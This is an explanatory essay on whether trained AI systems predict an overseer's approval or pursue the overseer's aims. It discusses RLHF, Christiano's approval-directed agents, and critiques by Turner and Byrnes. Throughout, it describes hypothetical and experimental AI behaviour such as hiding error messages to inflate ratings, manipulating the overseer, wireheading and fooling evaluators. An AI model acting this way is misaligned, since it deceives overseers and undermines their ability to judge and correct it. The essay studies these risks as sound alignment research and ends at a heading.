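# Predicting an Overseer's Approval versus Pursuing the Overseer's Aims

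## What is the difference between predicting approval and pursuing someone's aims?

Companies that build AI systems shape much of the systems' behaviour by scoring it. A person, or a program standing in for one, scores what a system produces, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works as long as good work gets high scores. But whoever gives the scores may be hurried or misinformed, and a system can learn to earn high scores without learning to do what the scores were meant to encourage. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a Toronto lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that a system may give answers that please people without "pursuing goals we intended".

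The overseer is the person, group or process that judges an AI system's actions and whose judgments shape its training. The overseer's aims are what the overseer is trying to achieve, which may differ from what the overseer says or rates highly at a given moment. Approval is the favourable judgment an overseer gives to an action, or would give on seeing it. Considered approval is the judgment the overseer would reach with more time and information. The grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a human rater, a learned model or a set of automatic tests. The grader and overseer can be the same person, but often a company's engineers are the overseer while hired raters and scripts do the grading.

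### How ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from human ratings or from a model fitted to them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the usual steps for training a language model this way. Developers first collect demonstrations of good answers and train the model to imitate them. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same request, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to the survey, Christiano and colleagues pioneered the method in 2017 on Atari games and robots, and Ouyang and colleagues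 scaled it up to large language models in 2022.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard tool for paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have the same number, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher answer to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Fitting means changing the numbers until the predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The last step trains the language model to maximise its average r, minus a penalty for differing too much from the model that learned by imitation.

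The overseer's aims affect this procedure only through their influence on the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, describes the ratings as partial observations of an underlying utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each piece of behaviour is. That is a fair description of the hope, but the fitted numbers will just as readily reflect anything else that sways a rater, such as length or a confident tone.

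For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the rater with an automatic check, such as a set of tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this variant as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Passing the tests is still a proxy for something else that the developers want.

A reward model is built to predict approval. That doesn't settle whether the language model trained against it also ends up choosing its actions by predicted approval.

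### A worked example

In an invented example, an overseer is responsible for a payroll program that sometimes drops an employee's overtime and shows an error message when it does. The overseer asks an AI system to fix the fault. The system finds that it could either repair the calculation, which would mean changing several files and leaving the code untidy, or add a short patch that hides the error message but leaves the calculation wrong.

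The overseer will skim the change and run the program once. On that basis, they would rate the untidy repair 6 out of 10 and the patch 8, because the patch is neat and makes the message disappear. But their aim is for people to get the right pay, and by that measure the repair is worth 9 and the patch 2.

An approval predictor, as used here, is a system that takes whichever action it expects the overseer to rate most highly, so it submits the patch. An aim-pursuer takes whichever action it expects to do most for the overseer's aims, so it submits the repair despite the lower rating. The two systems can agree on all the facts. Both may correctly predict the errors that the patch leaves in the pay slips and the rating of 8.

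If the overseer then adds a test that runs a pay slip with overtime and compares the total with the correct one, the patch fails and its rating drops to 1.

| Action | Rating without the test | Rating with the test | Worth to the overseer's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy repair | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Patch that hides the error message | 8 | 1 | 2 |

With the test in place both systems submit the repair. Someone who saw only the submissions could not tell which system had made which, and neither could a training process that had only the ratings to go on. (The test has also moved the overseer's actual approval of the patch close to their considered approval, since it supplied a fact that they lacked.)

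The approval predictor's choice still depends on how likely it thinks the overseer is to run the test. If it puts that probability at *p*, the patch has an expected rating of 8 − 7*p*, which is higher than the repair's 6 whenever *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%. The aim-pursuer's choice doesn't depend on *p*, because the patch is worth 2 whether or not anyone runs the test. Experiments described later try to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

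### Two gaps

People often confuse two problems here. The rating gap is the difference between the ratings and what serves the overseer's aims, as when the patch gets an 8 but is worth 2. It comes from the grading and would exist even if a human contractor had written the patch. The motive gap lies in the system itself, between what it bases its choices on and the overseer's aims. The approval predictor has this gap even when the rating is right, because it is still choosing based on the rating.

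Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction between specification gaming, where the developers gave the system a flawed specification, and goal misgeneralization, where the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives an example of each. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The paper stresses that the scoring was sound, since the agent earned its reward if and only if it got the coin, and that goal misgeneralization is enough by itself to produce a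 misaligned system.

But goal misgeneralization is a broader category than the difference in motive that matters here. The coin agent had learned a bad habit and had no notion of a grader. A language model might likewise hide error messages simply because such patches scored well in the past. That would be reward hacking (getting a high score by behaviour the designers did not want) without any beliefs about who gives the score or why. Reward-seeking, by contrast, means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and is called approval-seeking when the grader is a person. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that it is hard to spot because a reward-seeker and a model that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

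Accurate ratings therefore would not necessarily remove the difference in motive between the two systems. Suppose the overseer now rates the repair 9 and the patch 2, and every other rating in training is just as accurate. Both systems submit the repair and get a 9. Training changes a model in response to its scores, so equal scores don't favor one system over the other.

The two may behave differently later, when the system is working overnight on a program that nobody will review. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, that even with a perfect grader, a model could go wrong where grading is absent or no longer influences it. The aim-pursuer still repairs the calculation. What the approval predictor does depends on which approval it learned to predict. If it goes by the rating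 it will actually receive, it no longer has a reason to prefer the repair, because no rating is coming. If it goes by the rating the overseer would give on seeing the work, it behaves as before. Either behavior is possible after a spotless training record.

More varied training helps the coin agent, because once the coin moves around, running to the usual spot no longer earns reward. But Højmark and colleagues argue that varied training may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well in the new situations too, because they are also graded. This seems right, but it shows only that training could leave a motive gap in place, not that training tends to create one.

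Making a model pursue the overseer's aims would not correct the overseer's ratings either. The careless overseer still gives the model a 6 for the repair and would have given it an 8 for the patch, so further training on such ratings pushes the model towards the patch.

### What counts as the overseer's aims

So far the overseer's aim, correct pay, has been obvious, but often the aim is less clear. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things with which an AI system might align: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. The most relevant here are stated instructions, present intentions, and what the person would want on reflection.

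Stated instructions are too literal a guide to the overseer's aims. If the overseer had typed "make this error message go away", the patch would have fully satisfied the instruction. Gabriel cites King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly for points without finishing the race. Present intentions are a better guide because they include what the overseer meant, but they can still rest on a mistake. For example, the overseer may intend the program to apply an overtime rule without knowing that the rule changed last year.

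Wishes on reflection, meaning what the overseer would want if informed and thinking clearly, correct for that sort of mistake, but nobody can observe them. Someone has to decide how to correct the preferences people actually show. Gabriel adds that people who are well informed and reason soundly may still want to harm themselves or others. This is a reason to care about interests and moral values as well, since a system that faithfully served a malicious overseer would be pursuing the overseer's aims and would do a great deal of damage.

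Like revealed preferences, ratings are behavior from which an observer can try to infer what the overseer wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for those things but are the wrong target. Someone can apply this argument to ratings without accepting all of it, because ratings are a step further than preferences from the overseer's values, norms and reasons.

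In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H (here, the overseer) when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is one sense of pursuing someone's aims, and it depends on A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose A buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted but was wrong about what that was. Similarly, a system that misreads the overtime rules and submits a faulty repair in good faith has only made an error. A single bad patch is therefore weak evidence about what a system is pursuing.

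The definition also bears on which sense of "aims" should take priority when they conflict. For Christiano, an aligned system tries to follow the overseer's wishes about how to find out what the overseer wants. When deciding whether to ask, it weighs how much the decision matters to the overseer, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be. The relevant aims are therefore the overseer's present intentions, and the overseer's words and ratings are evidence of them. If the system suspects that some fact, such as the new overtime rule, would change the overseer's mind, it should usually tell them, since most people would want to know.

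Christiano concedes that all this is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he finds "what H wants" more troublesome. He does reject equating a system's motives with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few humans try to maximise it. Similarly, a model whose training rewarded high ratings may or may not pursue them. Christiano has kept to roughly this target. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called it "intent alignment". Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises the plan as building a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it".

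### What the prediction is for

The label "approval predictor" is slightly misleading, because any useful assistant has to predict what people will like. Even a well-motivated assistant would be of little help if it could not foresee that the overseer would hate an untidy repair, or would want a warning before it touched last month's pay slips. Christiano makes a similar point about knowledge in general when he says that an assistant who knows H better is a better assistant, though not a more aligned one.

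The two systems differ in how they use the forecast. In the payroll case, both expect an 8 for the patch and a 6 for the repair. The approval predictor ranks its options by those numbers, so it submits the patch. The aim-pursuer takes them as evidence that the overseer has missed something, because nobody who wanted correct pay and understood the patch would give it an 8. It therefore submits the repair with a note explaining that the message was reporting a real error, and the note may well raise the rating. Sycophancy uses the same forecasting skill to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. One proposal would have AI systems deliberately choose actions by predicted approval, based on the overseer's considered judgment instead of a quick rating. Accurate forecasts of what an overseer will say are therefore not, by themselves, a sign of a motive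 gap. The informative cases are those where the forecast favours one action and the overseer's aims favour another.

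## Why was it proposed that an AI should choose the actions its overseer would approve of?

In the payroll example, choosing by predicted approval leads to the wrong patch. Paul Christiano nevertheless proposed it as a way to build safer AI. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, describes an AI called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

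Arthur's choice = the action *a* with the highest E[Hugh's rating of *a* after long consideration]

Here E means the average over the answers Arthur thinks Hugh might give. With access to a system that understood English, Arthur could ask it how good Hugh would consider the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

Hugh doesn't have to give most of these ratings, because Arthur only predicts them. If Hugh had a few hours, he would notice that the payroll patch leaves the pay slips wrong, so Arthur expects a low rating for the patch and submits the repair instead. Arthur does the same overnight, when nobody will check.

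### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Christiano proposed that an AI choose the actions its overseer would approve of as an alternative to goal-directed agents. A goal-directed agent has a measure of how good outcomes are and takes the action it expects to lead to the best one. If its designers get the measure slightly wrong, the agent works towards the wrong outcome and has a reason to hide the error from people who would fix it.

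The designers could instead use Hugh's opinion of each outcome as the measure, but then he would have to judge entire futures. Christiano points out in *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up from about a year later, that such a future could span billions of years and be as alien to us as our world would be to the first farmers. Judging an action is easier, because Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Arthur's evidence gives a 70% chance that it is in box A. Hugh doesn't have to find out where the diamond is. If he thinks about the same evidence for as long as Arthur does, he will favour box A, so Arthur can choose just as well by predicting Hugh's opinion as by predicting the diamond's location.

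Outcomes still matter, since Hugh should give a higher rating to an action that he expects to have better consequences. But Arthur has to rely on Hugh's foresight. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good after studying them, and passes over a winning sacrifice that Hugh would never understand.

### The bridge example

Hugh's ratings can lead Arthur to take a bad gamble even if they always identify the best action. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has an expected rating of 0.01, so Arthur crosses. It would cross however terrible a collapse would be, because the ratings don't reflect the size of the loss.

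Hugh could remedy this by giving the rating of 1 to whichever action is best given what Arthur knows, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Or he could make the ratings reflect the size of the loss. If a collapse would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay from waiting, Hugh could give 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.999 to waiting.

| Rating method | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
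|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect losses | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ratings reflect losses | Wait | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The expected rating for crossing is unchanged, but waiting now has a higher one. With ratings of this kind, Arthur waits whenever the delay is less than 1% as bad as a collapse. Christiano recommends using both remedies, and says they are easier to apply if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

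### Would Arthur try to influence the ratings?

AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learning agent that takes whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, notes that such agents have an incentive to hack the system that supplies their rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the same problem, known as wireheading, in which an agent takes a shortcut to its reward sensor. If the reward comes from a person, one such shortcut is to manipulate that person.

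Christiano claimed that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments, even in a version that learns about approval only from ratings Hugh has entered. When a commenter questioned this, he gave the example of an action that raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2 but that Hugh always rates 0.1 below some alternative. Suppose the action raises ratings by lifting Hugh's mood, and that he would normally rate it 0.5 and the alternative 0.6. A reward maximiser lifts his mood because it then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same mood. The alternative is rated higher whether his mood is normal (0.6 to 0.5) or good (0.8 to 0.7), so Arthur has no reason to lift it.

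The commenter then suggested a harder case, in which Arthur could show Hugh an argument that would give Hugh alien values and a high opinion of Arthur. Christiano's analysis depends on four ratings, which the table below illustrates with invented numbers.

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from manipulated Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Hugh alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Manipulate Hugh | 0.1 | 1 |

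The reward maximiser manipulates Hugh because it would get 1 for doing so and only 0.9 for leaving him alone. Arthur first has to estimate the probability *p* that Hugh will have been manipulated when he gives the rating. Leaving him alone has an expected rating of 0.9 − 0.8*p*, and manipulating him 0.1 + 0.9*p*, so manipulation has the higher expected rating if *p* is above 8/17, or about 47%. But *p* depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, so the belief that it will manipulate Hugh can be self-fulfilling.

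Christiano conceded that it was hard to know which way Arthur would go. He proposed two protections. The first is to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control. The second is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Only the first column of the table then counts, and leaving Hugh alone wins by 0.9 to 0.1 whatever Arthur expects of itself. This removes the self-fulfilling incentive, provided that Arthur has learned that definition of approval. (Two later training methods, decoupled approval and MONA, develop related ideas.)

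### Few commitments and mild failures

One claimed benefit of approval-direction is that designers have to decide very little in advance. They might give a goal-directed agent the wrong goal, or a bad rule for reasoning about tiny probabilities or infinite quantities, and the agent might never correct the mistake. Arthur handles these issues as they arise, in whatever way Hugh would most approve of. It can also revise its own reasoning or change its overseer, if Hugh would approve.

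Correction by the overseer works the same way. Suppose Hugh tells Arthur to shut down, but Arthur believes it would serve Hugh better by continuing to run. Arthur still shuts down if Hugh would rate that action more highly. Arthur also wouldn't dissect Hugh's brain to learn more about his preferences, since it takes little insight to predict that he would object. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that the agent behaves cautiously only because it defers to Hugh, so the design doesn't explain how a system should reason about its own possible flaws.

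Christiano also expected mistakes in the specification to do little harm. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions superficially, Arthur would do half-hearted work but would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. He argued that people would soon notice the mistake unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. The payroll patch suggests that this exception is too narrow. A hurried Hugh would approve of the patch without meaning to conceal anything, and the patch would remove the error message that might have alerted him.

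Christiano later used the term "act-based" for a wider family of agents that act on what the user would want them to do now. The family includes approval-directed agents, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and agents that infer what the user would prefer them to do. He argued that all of them should tolerate errors, because even a crude model of people predicts that they don't want to be killed. Critics worried that a system might learn an overly neat rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and follow it with disastrous results. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction of human approval. That is true, but the system would have to recognise the error in situations unlike any it learned from.

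### Strengthening the overseer and the agent together

The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, it would in effect be a machine that follows Hugh's instructions.

Christiano gave several reasons why Hugh would still gain. Hugh could oversee many copies of Arthur at once, since the ratings are hypothetical. The imagined Hugh could also spend far longer on each decision than the real Hugh could, and use powerful computers and many assistants. He could judge very small steps, too. In chess, for instance, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final moves. If Arthur made billions of such choices a second and Hugh considered each one in depth, the whole system could be much smarter than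 Hugh.

Arthur could also help Hugh judge. Hugh and a weak Arthur would together oversee a slightly stronger Arthur, which would then help Hugh oversee the next. Christiano later developed this idea into a training method called amplification. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, another of his follow-ups, turns assisted oversight into a procedure. The system simply carries out most of the actions a learning algorithm proposes. In a small fraction of cases, a second algorithm decides whether to challenge the proposal, and if it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge with help from further AI assistants. The operator can keep up only if the AI systems are nearly as good at explaining their actions as at choosing them. Christiano calls this "a tall order", giving the example of a drone-flying system that would have to explain why each motor command was right.

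Giving the imagined Hugh a very long time to think might change his priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation, and he might then approve of things that the real Hugh would reject. Christiano therefore proposed asking only what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict and leaves less room for strange conclusions. But a few hours may be too short to understand what a capable system is doing. *Abstract approval-direction* treats it as a big open question whether people can become well enough informed through a process short enough to be practical, such as a week of work with AI assistants.

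In a discussion of *recent ai safety work*, a reader asked whether Arthur would be anything more than a digital copy of Hugh. The answer was that an approval-directed agent doesn't need to simulate a person. Even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

### Approving of the reasoning as well

So far only Arthur's outward actions depend on approval. Arthur also has to reason to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might choose each calculation to make its predictions more accurate, in which case its internal reasoning would still pursue a goal. Christiano suggested that Arthur could choose its calculations by approval too, running each one because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly. Arthur can't choose every calculation this way, because working out what Hugh would approve of also takes computation. At the lowest level,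 Arthur just follows its program and simple rules of thumb, as a goal-directed agent also must.

Christiano claimed that such an agent "wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings", whereas an agent that simply maximised Hugh's approval might find and take actions he wrongly rates highly. *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system that searches for unknown software flaws to give itself maximal approval. Hugh would disapprove of the search, so an internally approval-directed agent would never begin it.

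In the payroll example, Hugh would reject the step "look for a change that will fool me", but he would probably accept "list some short changes that make the error message disappear". That second step produces the bad patch. If the Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts would still overrate the patch, Arthur submits it without having looked for a way to deceive him. Internal approval-direction therefore keeps Arthur from deliberately searching for Hugh's mistakes, but Arthur can still act on one it comes across. Hugh can also misjudge the steps themselves, and one commenter objected that the proposal only moves his errors down a level.

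Nobody knew how to train such an agent either. Standard training adjusts a system's internal workings according to the results they produce, so it puts no direct pressure on how the system reaches those results. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. *Possibility of act-based agents*, a collection of doubts by IssaRice, includes the related worry that approval-direction may reduce to maximising a score, with the same problems as before.

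### Searching for actions that fool the evaluator

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that people should not build agents whose purpose is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, because a plan can get a high rating by fooling the evaluator. This problem arises even when the evaluator is hypothetical and the agent cannot bribe or threaten anyone, for example if the agent goes by how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while.

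Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. At first the two children behave alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve being near him. The first child has no reason to exploit mistakes in her evaluations, but as the second gets better at predicting her, he works a little less and spends more time around the gym teacher. A far more intelligent version of the second child would find stranger plans that she would rate even higher.

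The danger grows with the number of actions Arthur considers. Suppose each bad action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of fooling Hugh into giving it the top rating. If Arthur considers ten bad actions, the chance that at least one would fool Hugh is about 1 in 100,000. If it considers ten million, the chance is above 99.99%. If Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings well, it will find any such action and may take it. Turner accepts that the problem should be mild if an agent chooses among a few simple actions, but he expects serious trouble once an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English, which is much less than useful assistants already write.

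Christiano had acknowledged part of this. *Abstract approval-direction* warns that if people actually rate the actions in training, the system will optimise those actions so that merely viewing them distorts the raters' judgment. His main defence was for Hugh to consult other AI systems, which could expose an attempt to deceive him. They would help less against a threat, or against an attack on Hugh's computer that registered his approval before he could consult anyone. Christiano said it was unclear how well the defence would work once AI systems were much more intelligent than their users.

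Turner's alternative is to make the agent care about the aim itself. A critic replied in the comments that this can go wrong in a similar way. Someone who wants an AI to care about making diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of them, and a capable agent would then pursue pictures. The critic added that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its errors. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that approval-directed agents are a dead end, because Turner hasn't shown that instilling the right aim is easier than building a reliable evaluator. His point that an agent seeking approval can gain from flaws in Hugh's judgment still largely holds.

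### Byrnes's case from human pride

Christiano planned to build approval-directed agents through Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), a training scheme in which AI assistants help a person oversee each new system. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts that any version of IDA would work very well, but thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may be worth keeping without it.

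Byrnes builds on Demski's distinction between two problems. An agent that maximises the output of a scoring function has a reason to edit the function. Designers can avoid this by having the agent judge its plans with the current function, which gives a low score to "edit the function". An agent that maximises a person's evaluation has a similar reason to manipulate the person. Approval-direction applies the same remedy by judging plans according to the person's current views, and the person would object now to the plan "brainwash me".

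No human could inspect the billions of plans that an AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned model of the overseer, which may come to differ from the real person. The overseer's knowledge also limits the model. If the AI is inventing advanced nanotechnology, a model of today's overseer may be unable to interpret its plans.

According to Byrnes, human pride shows that a capable mind can work in roughly this way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval but doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Although the trick might later impress the real Hugh, the plan puts Alex off now because he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised innate drive that makes people feel good when they imagine someone they admire approving of them. An AI with similar motivations might refuse to deceive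 its overseer for the same reason. Byrnes grants that Alex might still play the trick if other motives were stronger.

One commenter doubted that humans are good evidence about the second problem. Very able people may gravitate towards mathematics because others can check their work there, so they too may be held back by the limits of their judges. The commenter also asked what would correct an imagined approver whose opinions drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the point was narrower. People can take pride in living up to a dead or fictional figure who could never evaluate their work, and they sometimes act on that pride even when they are confident that nobody will find out. Even if only a few people sometimes do this, it shows that a brain can work that way.

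Another commenter suggested that Alex might be honest because Hugh would turn against him if he discovered the trick, which would make the motive closer to ordinary prudence. The same commenter worried that an AI might come to seek imagined approval from copies of itself instead of from humans. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a plan for building such a system, and in a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says it is still an unsolved question what code would produce good social motives.

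## How much do ratings reveal about what the overseer wants?

The Bradley–Terry formula, with which developers fit a reward model, makes the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Rearranging it turns the proportion P of raters who prefer A into a difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 60% of hurried raters prefer the payroll patch to the repair. A well-fitted reward model then scores the patch higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The absolute scores are arbitrary, since adding 10 to both would leave the predicted 60% unchanged.

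That 0.41 accurately predicts what these raters choose, but treating it as a measure of how well the patch serves their aims requires an assumption about why they choose as they do. The standard assumption is that raters compare the true values of the options and make random mistakes, which are rarer when the values are further apart. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the probability of choosing one option over another as the logistic function of β times the difference in true value, where β is higher for more careful raters. A 60/40 split determines only the product, so the patch might be better by 0.41 (if β is 1) or by 4.1 (if β is 0.1). Still, if the assumption held, unlimited comparisons would determine the value of every option up to a constant and a choice of scale, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. Real raters violate the assumption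 in several ways.

### Telling goals from mistakes

A rater who picks the patch may want the error message gone and have chosen well, or may want correct pay and have missed the fault. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot show which is true. They model a person as a reward function, which contains the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

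Some of the pairs that fit the rater's behaviour perfectly are absurd. The rater might have no goals and approve patches by reflex. They might value exactly the choices they make, and so never make a mistake. Or they might always pick the option they consider worst. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

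Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit the data equally well, doesn't help either. They measure the complexity of a pair of goals and planner by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd pairs contain almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as possible. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a little extra code, so a sensible account of a person is barely simpler than one that gives them the opposite goals.

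The sensible account is also likely to be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the results on simplicity also depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. But neither caveat affects the basic point that an observer can't infer goals from behaviour without adding an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour.

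People make such assumptions all the time, and they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The Bradley–Terry formula relies on a crude assumption of this kind, that every mistake is random noise. If most raters overlook the wrong pay slips for the same reason, the fitted reward model will represent that mistake as a preference for patches.

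### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues study a rater who sees a log of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the agent by its expected value under that belief. The overestimation error is the amount by which this perceived value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They compare the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that looks best to the rater with the policy that is truly best, and define two ways in which training can go wrong:

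- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the rater as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the agent reduces the average underestimation error, but does less good overall.

They prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The attempt succeeds half the time, adding 10 if it succeeds and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. The rater would dislike this, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than a visible one. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely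 that the agent never tried (total value 1) and that it hid a failure (total value −5), and so values the outcome at −2 on average. The rater correctly values a visible failure at −4. Hiding errors therefore improves the agent's ratings, and would do so as long as the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6, or about 83%.

In their example of overjustification, the agent can install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success has a value of 5 and failure a value of −1, and the two are again equally likely. The default log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A longer log would prove that the installation worked, but it annoys the rater, which reduces the value of success by 1. Suppose that when the log doesn't mention NumPy, the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed it successfully. The agent then gets the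 best ratings by producing the long log, which the rater doesn't want.

| Task | Action | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA | Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| CUDA | Don't try | 1 | −2 |
| NumPy | Install with the default log | 2 | −0.25 |
| NumPy | Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| NumPy | Don't try | 0 | 0.5 |

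A more trusting rater doesn't solve the problem. If the rater puts a 90% chance on silent success, skipping NumPy looks worth 4.5 to them, and the agent skips it. In simulations with these settings, standard RLHF learned the behaviour the theory predicts in each case.

Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater sees and believes. With this description, the algorithm recovered the best behaviour in both NumPy cases, but not in the CUDA case above. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values. The algorithm could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed, balance it with a low value for ordinary success, and still predict every rating correctly. These were tiny problems with a simulated rater whose beliefs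 the researchers knew exactly, whereas developers working with real raters would also have to estimate those beliefs.

Since then, developers have increasingly moved grading from people to software. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from human judgments of individual answers to reusable checks, written scoring guides and AI judges. This changes what the grader can see, but the grader can still miss a lot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check on the final answer ignores the steps that led to it. A model that reasons its way to the answer therefore gets the same score as one that guesses it and invents the reasoning.

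An AI judge can also miss a fault that is visible in the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to difficult requests. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command meant to remove inactive users, so that it would remove every user. They asked models to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback about the fault. They then gave a strong AI judge pairs of revisions in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the error. The judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time when a large model wrote the revisions, and 80.9% of the time when a smaller model did. If developers trained on these preferences, the reward for fixing such errors would be much weaker than the reward for whatever else influenced the judge.

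### Raters who want different things

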